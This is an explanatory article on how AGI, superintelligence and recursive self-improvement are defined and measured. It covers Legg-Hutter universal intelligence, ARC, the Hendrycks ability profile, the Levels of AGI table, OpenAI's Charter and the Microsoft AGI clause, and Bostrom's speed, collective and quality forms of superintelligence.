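# AGI, superintelligence and the claim that AI progress will compound: definitions and evidence

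## What do AGI, superintelligence and recursive self-improvement mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with broad, roughly human-level ability. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive domains. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI helps develop more capable AI, which then contributes more to further development. AGI and ASI are levels of ability, and most long-range AI forecasts include one or both as milestones. RSI is a possible way to get from AGI to ASI, and a major reason some forecasters expect that transition to happen quickly.

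None of these terms has an agreed definition. METR's *AGI*, a briefing by a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, gives the common definition of AGI, a hypothetical system that would match or exceed human abilities across the vast majority of cognitive tasks. IEEE's *Artificial general intelligence*, a reference page from the engineering association, contrasts AGI with narrow AI, such as a translation or game-playing program that does well at its own task but cannot apply what it has learned to other tasks. IEEE adds that there is no agreed test for whether a system has reached AGI. Two people can therefore agree on everything a model does and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

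### Where the words come from

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" goes back at least to Gubrud (1997), *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about arms races written for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. Gubrud argued that people, more than materials or machines, had limited the pace of weapons development in the Cold War, because people tire, make mistakes and resist orders. Advanced AGI would remove that limit. He defined it as systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can reason with general knowledge, and that could do the work of a human mind in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations. The systems did not have to be conscious or modelled on the brain, as long as they could replace people in jobs from running a mine to planning a battle.

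Gubrud also thought that reproducing human intelligence would probably mean surpassing it, so the distinction between AGI and superintelligence was unclear from the start. He argued that a computer that could reason like a person would never need rest, would have direct access to fast calculation, and could be copied without twenty years of schooling.

The phrase became common through other people. Goertzel recounts in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on approaches to powerful, broadly capable AI, provisionally titled "Real AI". He dropped that title because narrow AI is real AI too, as he explained in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, an AI researcher who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial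 General Intelligence". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's earlier use only some years later.

One existing alternative was "strong AI", a term used by the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Goertzel disliked its implication that all other AI was weak, since the chess computer Deep Blue, for example, was strong at chess. Philosophers also already used the term for a claim about whether machines have minds. Goertzel had reservations about "AGI" as well. He pointed out that no real system is totally general. Each is better at some kinds of problem than at others, so one system can only be more general than another.

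The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote an influential definition of "superintelligence" in 1997, at about the same time as Gubrud's paper. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and counts social skills and wisdom among those fields as well as creativity in science. A program that beats every human at mathematics but at nothing else therefore does not qualify. The definition leaves open what the intellect runs on and whether it has experiences. It excludes companies and the scientific community, which can do things that no individual can, because they are not intellects and they perform much worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, the scientific community cannot hold a real-time conversation.

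*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with popularising the term "recursive self-improvement" and says it is plausible that he originated it, in writings from 2001 onwards that extended a 1965 argument by the mathematician I. J. Good. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, June 2001) used the phrase "recursive self-enhancement". Its default scenario was a single "seed AI", a program built to improve itself, which would become superintelligent very quickly by human standards. The now familiar wording appears in the abstract of *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002), which lists recursive self-improvement as one of the advantages that an artificial mind might have over an evolved one.

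Writers have since used "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) in several senses. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, kept the demanding one, in which software must get better at improving itself, not just get better. Cunningham and colleagues found that some authors count any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would include almost every technology in history, while others count only a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. Still others emphasize feedback or acceleration and do not require full automation. An announcement that RSI "has begun" can therefore be trivial or very significant, depending on the definition.

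### How a frontier model improves

The seed AI of 2001 was a program that would rewrite itself, whereas present systems improve when a company builds a new model to succeed the old one. A frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) is a neural network, which uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to turn an input into an output. During training, computers run huge amounts of text and other data through the network and gradually adjust the parameters to improve its predictions. Further training rewards the model for giving useful answers and finishing tasks.

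A developer can improve its next model in three main ways. It can use more training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into building the model, usually together with more parameters. It can use more or better data. Or it can find better algorithms, which include the design of the network, the training procedure and the many small techniques that make both work.

Researchers measure progress in algorithms by algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a new method reaches last year's level with half the compute, algorithmic efficiency has doubled, and the developer can either use less compute or use the same amount to train a better model. Cunningham and colleagues give the simple example of GPT-2, a 2019 language model. By 2026, algorithmic progress had cut the training compute needed to match its prediction error by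 a factor of about 700. They note that a fuller account would also cover what models can do with their predictions and whether the savings are the same for small and large models.

Most of the ideas come from researchers and engineers at the companies. Someone proposes a change, tests it on a small model and compares the result with the old method. Changes that help go into the next large training run. The tests use computation, called experimental compute, on chips that could otherwise be used for training. Other people collect, filter and write data, and a separate industry designs and makes the chips. According to an assessment that IEEE summarises, AI systems still depend on people to formulate the problem, choose the architecture and prepare the training data.

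AI nonetheless helps with several parts of this work. Coding agents, which are models that write and run programs with little supervision, now do some of the engineering, and models can also produce or grade training data. In the baseline model of Cunningham and colleagues, human labour and AI capabilities together produce better algorithms, which combine with training compute to produce more capable AI. People call this circle the feedback loop in AI research. Running the AI assistants also takes computation, known as inference compute, so the loop needs chips at every stage, even where it needs fewer people.

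### Two yardsticks

Any claim about the speed of progress needs a measure of capability, and two have become common. METR's time horizon expresses ability as a length of task. METR assembles a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and measures or estimates how long each takes a skilled person. It then runs a model on the tasks repeatedly and records how often it succeeds. Models tend to succeed on short tasks and fail on long ones, so METR fits a falling curve to the results. In simplified form the chance of success is

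$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where *t* is the time the task takes a person, β sets how steeply success falls off, and *h* is the time horizon. When *t* equals *h* the chance is exactly one half, which is why people speak of the 50% time horizon. An 80% horizon comes from the same curve and is shorter.

METR's January 2026 table put GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, at 214 minutes. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values of recent models by up to 20%. A model may take minutes or all day to finish a task that takes a person three and a half hours, so the figure does not measure how long GPT-5 can work at a stretch. It also does not mean that GPT-5 can do half of all the jobs that take a person that long, because most jobs look little like METR's tasks. METR warned in May 2026 that its current tasks could not reliably measure values above 16 hours.

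The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, addresses a different difficulty. Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI, wear out as models approach full marks, and models from different years have often sat different tests. Epoch therefore estimates a capability *C* for every model and a difficulty *D* for every benchmark at the same time, choosing the values that best reproduce all the scores it has collected. The expected score is

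$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (C - D)}}$$

with α for how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Since some models have taken both old tests and new ones, the method can compare a model of 2023 with one of 2026 that shares no test with it.

The ECI has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, and 150 to GPT-5. GPT-4, from March 2023, scores about 126. Scores can be compared by their differences but not by their ratios, so it makes no sense to call GPT-5 19% more capable than GPT-4. Cunningham and colleagues, who use the ECI in their calculations, caution that both measures have flaws.

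### Constant, exponential and superexponential growth

Constant growth adds the same amount in every period, as in 10, 20, 30, 40, 50. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor each period, as in 10, 20, 40, 80, 160, so its doubling time stays constant, at one period in this example. In superexponential growth the factor itself rises, so the doubling time shrinks, as in 10, 20, 60, 240, 1,200, where the factor rises from 2 to 3, 4 and then 5. All three series begin with 10 and 20, so it takes a longer run of data to tell them apart, and a much longer one if the measurements are noisy.

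The phrase "progress is accelerating" could describe any of these cases. An exponential series speeds up in the sense that each step is bigger than the last, but its percentage growth rate stays constant. Whether progress appears to accelerate also depends on the measure. GPT-4's time horizon was about three and a half minutes, so the two models that are 24 points apart on the ECI differ in time horizon by a factor of roughly sixty on METR's original figures. If the time horizon doubled every year while the ECI rose by the same number of points every year, a chart of the time horizon would show exponential growth and a chart of the ECI would show linear growth, and both would be correct.

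### Three claims that people run together

Discussions of AGI often conflate three claims that need separate evidence: that AI will reach a given level of capability, that AI will help to build AI, and that progress will therefore keep speeding up.

An AI system could reach human level and still do little AI research. It might cost more to run than the researchers it would replace, companies might be slow to reorganise around it, or a government might forbid its use. Cunningham and colleagues call AI research automatable once AI can, on its own and at equal cost, make improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers. They point out that people could still go on doing the work because of regulation or slow adoption. AI can also help to build AI well before anyone would call it AGI. For example, a coding agent that could not run a shop or teach a class can still speed up an engineer's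 work.

AI can help with research without making progress accelerate. Suppose that each new model makes a laboratory's researchers 10% more productive than the last one did, but the next improvement of the same size takes 20% more work to find. If the first model took ten months, the next three take about 10.9, 11.9 and 13.0 months, so progress slows even though AI helps at every step. If the productivity gain is 30% instead, the next three take about 9.2, 8.5 and 7.9 months, and progress speeds up. In this example, progress accelerates only if productivity grows by a larger percentage than the work required.

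Researchers disagree about whether fully automating AI research would cause an intelligence explosion. Good wrote in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause one. Cunningham and colleagues argue that it may not happen if ideas become harder to find or if another input, such as chips for running experiments, is in short supply.

AI progress can also speed up for reasons unrelated to AI doing AI research. A company that doubles its spending on chips and staff may well get better models sooner, and the speed-up will last as long as the higher spending continues. Cunningham and colleagues therefore define self-sustaining acceleration as acceleration that AI can maintain without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. Superexponential progress during a period of rapidly rising investment does not by itself meet that definition.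 Acceleration could also be narrow, with models improving ever faster at tuning training code but far more slowly at most other work.

"Intelligence explosion" is a stronger term still, and it has two meanings. Many authors use it for a feedback-driven surge that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues use it in a mathematical sense, to mean that capabilities go to infinity in finite time. If a quantity takes 12 months to double, then 6, then 3, and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into 24 months. No physical process can follow such a curve to its end, but one could follow it for a few doublings, which would be enough for an explosion in the first sense.

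## How is AGI defined, and what does each definition measure?

To test whether a system meets the common definition of AGI, someone must first choose the cognitive tasks, the people to compare it with and a way to combine the results. Researchers and companies have made these choices very differently.

### Performance across all environments

The most abstract definition makes no reference to people. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) extracted what well-known informal definitions of intelligence have in common and expressed it mathematically. In words, they define intelligence as an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

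An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions, such as a person or a program. An environment is whatever responds to those actions. It also sends the agent a reward, a number for how good the agent's current situation is. In one example, the environment tosses two coins each round, and the agent keeps them if it correctly guesses the number of heads. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent agent will notice after some rounds and change its guess. Almost any game, puzzle or test fits this form.

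The formula for universal intelligence is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here π is the agent and Υ(π) is its score. Each μ is one environment, and *E* is the set of all environments that have computable rules and a total reward of at most 1. *V* is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. *K*(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The weight, 2 to the power −*K*(μ), halves with every extra bit, so an environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about one in a million. The score is the sum of the expected rewards, each multiplied by its environment's weight.

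The weights must be unequal because *E* is infinite, and equal positive weights over an infinite set cannot add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 and predicts 10 is using Occam's razor, since a more complicated formula also fits those four numbers but gives 58 as the next one.

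The formula distinguishes general ability from skill at one task. The chess computer Deep Blue would get a very high reward at chess, but chess is a single environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue would get little reward in any other. A crude learner that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher, because it can exploit simple patterns in many environments.

Nobody can compute the score, because it depends on *K*, which is uncomputable. Proving that a program is the shortest one for a given description requires knowing what every shorter program produces. Some programs never stop, and no general method can distinguish these from programs that are merely slow. A search can therefore keep finding shorter programs but cannot in general prove that it has found the shortest. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes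 the measure as "only asymptotically computable", which makes it hard to build a practical test from it. Any real test can use only a finite sample of environments.

The weights also depend on the programming language used, because the same program can be longer in one language than in another. Legg and Hutter note that changing the language changes *K* by no more than a fixed number of bits, which they expect to be small for reasonable languages, but a difference of 20 bits changes a weight by a factor of about a million. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The objection matters because, with these weights, an agent suited to simple artificial worlds can score higher than one suited to the complicated world people live in. Legg and Hutter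 suggest that humans, whose brains are specialised for human senses, might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms.

The top of the scale is AIXI, a theoretical perfect agent that is uncomputable. No point on the scale corresponds to human level, so the scale defines "more general" but not AGI.

### Efficiency of learning

A universal intelligence score does not depend on how an agent acquired its ability, so a system with useful knowledge built in can score as well as one that had to learn everything. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) considers this a basic mistake in how AI researchers measure progress. With unlimited built-in knowledge or unlimited training data, developers can give a system any level of skill at a task. Suppose two programs play a new card game equally well, one after ten million practice games and the other after twenty. They have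 the same skill, but the second has learned far more from each game.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, which is roughly how much skill a system gains across a range of tasks relative to the prior knowledge and experience it needed. Tasks unlike those it has already met count for more. By this definition, an expert who learned slowly and now outperforms everyone is highly skilled but not necessarily highly intelligent.

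He designed a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), to apply the idea. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured "before" and "after" grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns one into the other, such as filling in every closed shape, and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles rely on knowledge as close as possible to what people are born with, so schooling and a large store of facts should help little. *PotARCin* (2026) treats the example pairs as the experience in the definition and the rule as the skill. ARC thus measures learning within one puzzle, which takes minutes, rather than the learning a new employee does over months.

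AI models have since come close to the maximum score on the first version, ARC-AGI-1, and two harder versions have followed. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), ARC-AGI-2 was a response to systems that had beaten the first version by using more computation. ARC-AGI-3 replaced the fixed puzzles with interactive environments that the solver must explore.

Results are usually reported as the percentage of puzzles solved, which measures skill but not the efficiency that the definition refers to. Measuring efficiency also requires counting the resources the solver used. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of ARC systems, found that systems with similar accuracy differed in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand. The example pairs are also not a model's only experience, because a developer can train it on large numbers of similar puzzles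 beforehand. Chollet warned about gaining skill this way.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* also raises the possibility that ARC measures only aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence, but doubts that it covers everything people mean by the word. For some purposes, skill may matter more than learning efficiency. A hospital choosing a diagnostic system, for example, would want to know how often it is right, however much training it needed.

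### A human cognitive profile

A third approach borrows from human intelligence testing. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that equals or surpasses one well-educated adult in both the range of mental abilities and the level of skill in each. The paper breaks this standard down using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which comes from more than a century of statistical work on which mental tests the same people tend to do well on. The theory has a general factor at the top, broad abilities below it and many narrow abilities below those. Most major intelligence tests given individually now follow it, explicitly or implicitly.

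The framework has ten broad abilities, each worth 10 points, and a total of 100% means AGI. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that the framework omits six physical or sensory domains of the human model, including smell and touch. Hendrycks and colleagues left out motor skills and touch deliberately, because they wanted to measure the mind rather than its sensors or limbs. The current version of their paper gives two models the following points.

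| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---:|---:|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Full marks for mathematics require mastery of subjects from arithmetic to calculus, but not the ability to do research. The zero for memory storage means that neither model could retain new information from recent experience as a person does. Developers work around this by giving the model long documents or a search tool each time. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. The scores no longer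 describe the best AI, because in August 2026 the Hendrycks team's website still listed only these two models, although companies had released several stronger ones.

The framework describes tasks without fixing a set of questions, and anyone can grade a model by hand. This makes it harder for a company to train its model on the test, but two careful graders can reach different totals.

Equal weighting causes a more basic problem. Suppose that a system scores 100% on nine abilities and zero on the tenth. The arithmetic mean, which adds the scores and divides by ten, is 90%. The geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes the tenth root, is zero:

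$$\frac{9 \times 100 + 0}{10} = 90 \qquad\qquad \sqrt[10]{100^{9} \times 0} = 0$$

An arithmetic mean lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another, while a geometric mean gives a total of zero if any ability is completely absent. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that a system that retains nothing between sessions can be called generally intelligent, however well it scores on other abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues concede much of this. They describe a system that scores 90% but has no long-term memory storage as having a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the score for each ability alongside the total.

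Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, recalculated the scores with a family of averages that runs from the arithmetic mean to much stricter ones. Using an earlier version of the original paper, which gave GPT-5 58%, he got a geometric mean of 16%. He replaced the zero for memory storage with one part in a million, because a single zero makes the geometric mean zero. Alternative value a million times smaller would have given about 4%. His preferred measure, which averages over the whole family, gives GPT-5 24% and GPT-4 7%, but it depends on the same arbitrary constant.

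The strict averages are also very sensitive to small changes near zero. On the current scores, raising GPT-5's memory storage from 0 to 3 points would lift its arithmetic mean from 57% to 60% and its geometric mean from zero to about 54%. Someone born deaf who scored nothing on auditory processing would also have a geometric mean of zero, despite plainly having general intelligence.

The choice of average affects claims about how far away AGI is, but not whether a system is AGI under this definition, since any of these averages reaches 100% only when all ten scores do. The table doesn't show that GPT-5 is 57% of the way to AGI, because the last missing ability might take far more or far less time to achieve than the first nine.

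### Graded levels

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced the single threshold with a scale. They compared nine earlier definitions and case studies, from Alan Turing's onwards, and drew principles from them, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises. A system qualifies by what it can do, not how it does it, so it does not have to be conscious. It does not have to be in use either, since legal, ethical or safety concerns may keep a capable system off the market. The tasks used to test it should be ones that people value in real life.

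The table in "Levels of AGI" grades AI systems by comparing their performance with that of skilled adults. It also separates narrow systems, which do one task or a well-defined set of tasks, from general ones, which do a wide range of non-physical tasks and can learn new skills. "Skilled" here means having the relevant skill, so a translation system is compared with people who can translate.

| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General systems in 2023 |
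|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | People doing small paid tasks online |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | Not yet achieved |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammar checkers, image generators | Not yet achieved |
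| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | Not yet achieved |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than 100% of humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | Not yet achieved |

In the table, a chess program can be superhuman without being AGI, and ChatGPT in 2023 can be general but mostly not very good. Superintelligence is Level 5 in the general column. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) uses the same table to suggest a different route, in which a system first becomes expert in some fields and then extends that level to others.

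In the general column, Level 2 ("Competent") requires more than any person can do, because nobody matches the median lawyer, accountant and translator at once. In that respect it is a higher standard than that of Hendrycks and colleagues, who compare a system with one well-educated adult and expressly not with the combined knowledge of all such adults. But it is less strict in that a system has to reach the median only on most tasks, not all of them. A model that cannot form new memories might therefore qualify if enough tasks don't require it to.

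Morris and colleagues left open how many tasks count as "most" and which tasks to include. A system at the 99th percentile on 60% of tasks and below an unskilled person on the rest could be called a virtuoso or an emerging AGI, depending on how one interprets "most". In *Defining AI Agents*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) object to treating generality as a choice between "narrow" and "general", and propose five levels for it as well.

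Choosing the tasks also involves values, because testers who want tasks that people value have to decide whose values to use. This applies even to *Levels of AGI*, which *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) counts among the "purportedly deflationary" accounts that claim only to provide a common language. Google DeepMind has since added *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which proposes a taxonomy of the aspects of human cognition that an AGI should be able to match. This brings the company's approach closer to a cognitive profile.

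### Economic substitution

Companies have more often defined AGI by the work it could do. OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and the wording had not changed by August 2026. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a looser definition, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans".

The Charter definition measures whether AI can replace human labour, so a brilliant system that needs constant supervision would not qualify. But "most" could mean most occupations, most hours worked or most wages earned, and the choice affects which systems qualify. The Charter also does not specify whether physical work counts. If it does, a system that cannot cook, build or nurse might not qualify even if it outperformed every office worker. METR uses a more specific definition, under which AGI can take over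 nearly all non-physical work and do it as well as an expert, even on complex projects that last months.

What counts as valuable work also changes as AI improves. When software can do a task almost for free, the price of the task falls and people move to other work. A system might therefore outperform people at most of the work that was valuable in 2018 but not at most of the work that is valuable in 2030.

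OpenAI needed a firmer definition than this for its contracts. When Microsoft invested in the company in 2019, OpenAI planned to license to it only some of its "pre-AGI technologies", so Microsoft could lose a great deal if OpenAI declared AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) cites a December 2024 report by the news site The Information about an undisclosed agreement from 2023. Under that agreement, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion.

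Profits are easier to check than general intelligence, but they don't measure it. Hendrycks and colleagues object that the iPhone has generated billions in economic value without being intelligent. A fully general system might also earn nothing because its owner gives it away or a government bans it. The test as reported was also about the *ability* to generate the profits, so someone would still have had to forecast them. A related proposal, which METR traces to Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella, is to look for economic growth of 10% a year. That would measure AI's effect on the economy, which depends on how quickly people adopt it as well as on what it can do.

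In October 2025 the two companies changed the procedure. Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft's rights to models and products, including models developed after AGI, would last until 2032 whether or not the panel confirmed AGI. In a joint statement in February 2026, which Willison quotes, the companies kept the contractual definition and the procedure unchanged.

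The arrangement lasted about six months. Under an amendment that OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft announced on 27 April, OpenAI's payments continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft keeps a licence through 2032, but it is no longer exclusive. The announcement mentions neither AGI nor the panel. Willison, The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* and Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) infer from these terms that the clause has ended, and Exame adds that the panel no longer exists. None of the main published terms now depends on whether anyone has built AGI. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes a similar shift in OpenAI's new principles, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, published at about the same time and which put less emphasis on AGI than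 the Charter does.

### Is general intelligence one thing?

Some prominent researchers think the word "general" is a mistake. The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik argues that there is no such thing as general intelligence, natural or artificial. In her view, people have several cognitive capacities that trade off against one another. Young children explore widely but are poor at carrying out plans, while adults pursue known goals efficiently but are more likely to overlook unexpected possibilities. If improving one capacity weakens another, a single score doesn't show which capacities got weaker.

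Psychologists who study intelligence tests reply that people who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in the others. Fourati explains that this pattern is the evidence for a general factor. Hendrycks and colleagues also cite evidence that many capabilities of AI systems correlate strongly with the computation used in training. Neither finding settles the matter. The human pattern describes differences between people, who all have similar brains, and it may not hold for machines. For example, GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and zero for memory storage, which would be an extraordinary combination in a person. And even if capabilities rise together with computation, some can remain far behind.

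Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who helped to develop modern neural networks, objects for a different reason. He holds that human intelligence is itself highly specialised, and that people think of it as general because they cannot imagine the problems they are unable to solve. Part of his case is a counting argument. With *n* inputs that can each be on or off, there are

$$2^{2^{n}}$$

possible rules for giving a yes-or-no answer. Ten inputs already allow more than 10 to the power 300 rules, and the optic nerve has about a million fibres. A brain that can store *B* bits can hold at most 2 to the power *B* different rules. However generous the estimate of *B*, people can learn only a vanishingly small share of what they could in principle be asked to see.

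Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied in December 2025 that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He argued that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but that the human brain can in principle learn an enormous range of things, and that humans have gone from hunting and gathering to chess and aircraft. LeCun answered that the disagreement was largely about vocabulary, because he objects to using "general" to mean "human-level".

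LeCun's counting argument is correct, but nearly all the rules it counts are patternless. Such a rule can be described only by listing its answer for every possible input, and no practical problem has that form. Legg and Hutter's formula likewise gives almost no weight to environments that need extremely long descriptions. LeCun's argument therefore refutes a claim that hardly any definition of AGI makes. It does support Goertzel's reservation about his own term, that a real system can be more general than another but never totally general.

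Gopnik's objection is stronger, particularly against definitions that produce a total score. If two systems each score 50% with different strengths, only the choice of weights determines which is more general. The objection is weaker against definitions that count tasks. A system could outperform people at most work with a collection of quite separate skills, just as someone can be the best all-round athlete at a competition without there being a single athletic ability. Knowing which tasks the system can do may be enough for a forecast about jobs or research.

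### Physical work, autonomy, reliability and cost

Whether a system could take over a job or a research project depends on several things that most of the definitions barely cover. The clearest example is reliability, because none of the definitions sets an error rate for long pieces of work. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time but cannot correct its mistakes will complete a 100-step project only about 37% of the time. A typical professional might make just as many mistakes but complete the project more often by catching most of them.

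A system that matches a good engineer but costs ten times as much to run could also satisfy every cognitive definition while replacing hardly any engineers. Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. They also treat the ability to do AI research without human input as a separate milestone that could arrive before or after AGI.

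| Definition | Physical tasks | Autonomy | Reliability | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | No specific ones; any kind of sensor or body may be used | Agent chooses every action; the environment supplies the goal | High average reward; no minimum in any one environment | No limit on computation |
| Skill-acquisition efficiency (ARC-AGI) | None in the ARC puzzles | Not specified | Share of puzzles solved; no threshold in the definition | Counts prior knowledge and experience, not money |
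| Ten-ability profile | None; sight and hearing count, touch and movement do not | Not required; the tester sets the tasks | Mastery of all ten abilities, including avoidance of false recall | No limit, though there are tests of speed |
| *Levels of AGI* | None | Not required; a separate scale covers it | A set percentile of skilled adults on most tasks | No limit; deployment not required |
| OpenAI's Charter | Unclear; depends on what counts as "most" work | "Highly autonomous" | Better than humans at the work; no error rate | Not specified |
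| $100 billion profit test | None | None | Only as much as customers will pay for | Revenue has to exceed costs by about $100 billion in total |

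## What would count as superintelligence?

Definitions of AGI differ mostly over which tasks to count, while definitions of superintelligence differ more over whom to compare the system with and how large its lead must be. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gives the most quoted definition, an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". I. J. Good's "ultraintelligent machine" of 1965 was much the same idea. Neither man put a number on the lead, but the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, requires a superintelligence to lead the best humans by twice as much as those humans lead the median professional.

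### Speed, collective and quality

Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, only much faster. Suppose a mind runs 100 times faster than a person's and never sleeps. In a 168-hour week, it would do 16,800 hours of thinking, which would take someone working 40 hours a week, 48 weeks a year, almost nine years. The advantage disappears whenever the mind has to wait for the outside world. If it orders a laboratory test that takes two days, it waits for what feels like 200 days and gets the result no sooner than anyone else.

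A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing system across many very general fields. Bostrom's 1998 definition excluded companies and the scientific community, but in his 2014 book they are collective intelligences. They fall short of superintelligence, though a much larger or better organised collective might qualify. A million copies of a competent engineer, working non-stop for a week, would do about 87,500 working years of work. They would be very good at checking a huge program for errors, because each copy could check a few pages. They might do little better than one engineer on a proof that depends on a single idea, because copies of the same mind tend to miss the same things.

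A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Bostrom explains it by comparison with other animals, whose limits have little to do with speed or numbers. A million chimpanzees thinking 100 times faster would still not learn algebra. Similarly, people can keep only a handful of items in mind at once. A mind that could keep a whole operating system in view might immediately notice a conflict between two distant parts that a team of programmers would take months to find or never find.

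Bostrom argues that each form of superintelligence could eventually build the other two, so in the long run they can achieve the same things. Some forms are easier to recognise than others, because anyone can time a system's output or count its copies. Ordinary chatbots already write faster than people and run in huge numbers, but that makes them superintelligent only if each copy can also do the full range of human thinking.

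### Better than whom?

The lowest threshold in common use is that a system outperforms every individual person, even if only narrowly. *Levels of AGI* sets this requirement for its top level, "Superhuman". METR likewise describes superintelligence as more capable at intellectual tasks than 100% of skilled humans.

The Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, sets a higher threshold. It describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". "All humans" could mean each person separately or everyone working together, though the first reading is more natural. The difference matters because the signatories want a ban on development until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. A draft Senate bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie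 Sanders (2026) quotes this demand.

Organisations can do things that none of their members could do alone, such as designing an airliner. A system could therefore outperform every individual and still do worse than a good company. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most fields and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations.

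Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, goes further in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), where he describes "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He calls this "powerful AI" rather than AGI. Its developer could run millions of copies. Each would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, work on its own for days or weeks, and think and act 10 to 100 times faster than a person. In Bostrom's terms, most of the advantage comes from speed and numbers, and a smaller part from quality.

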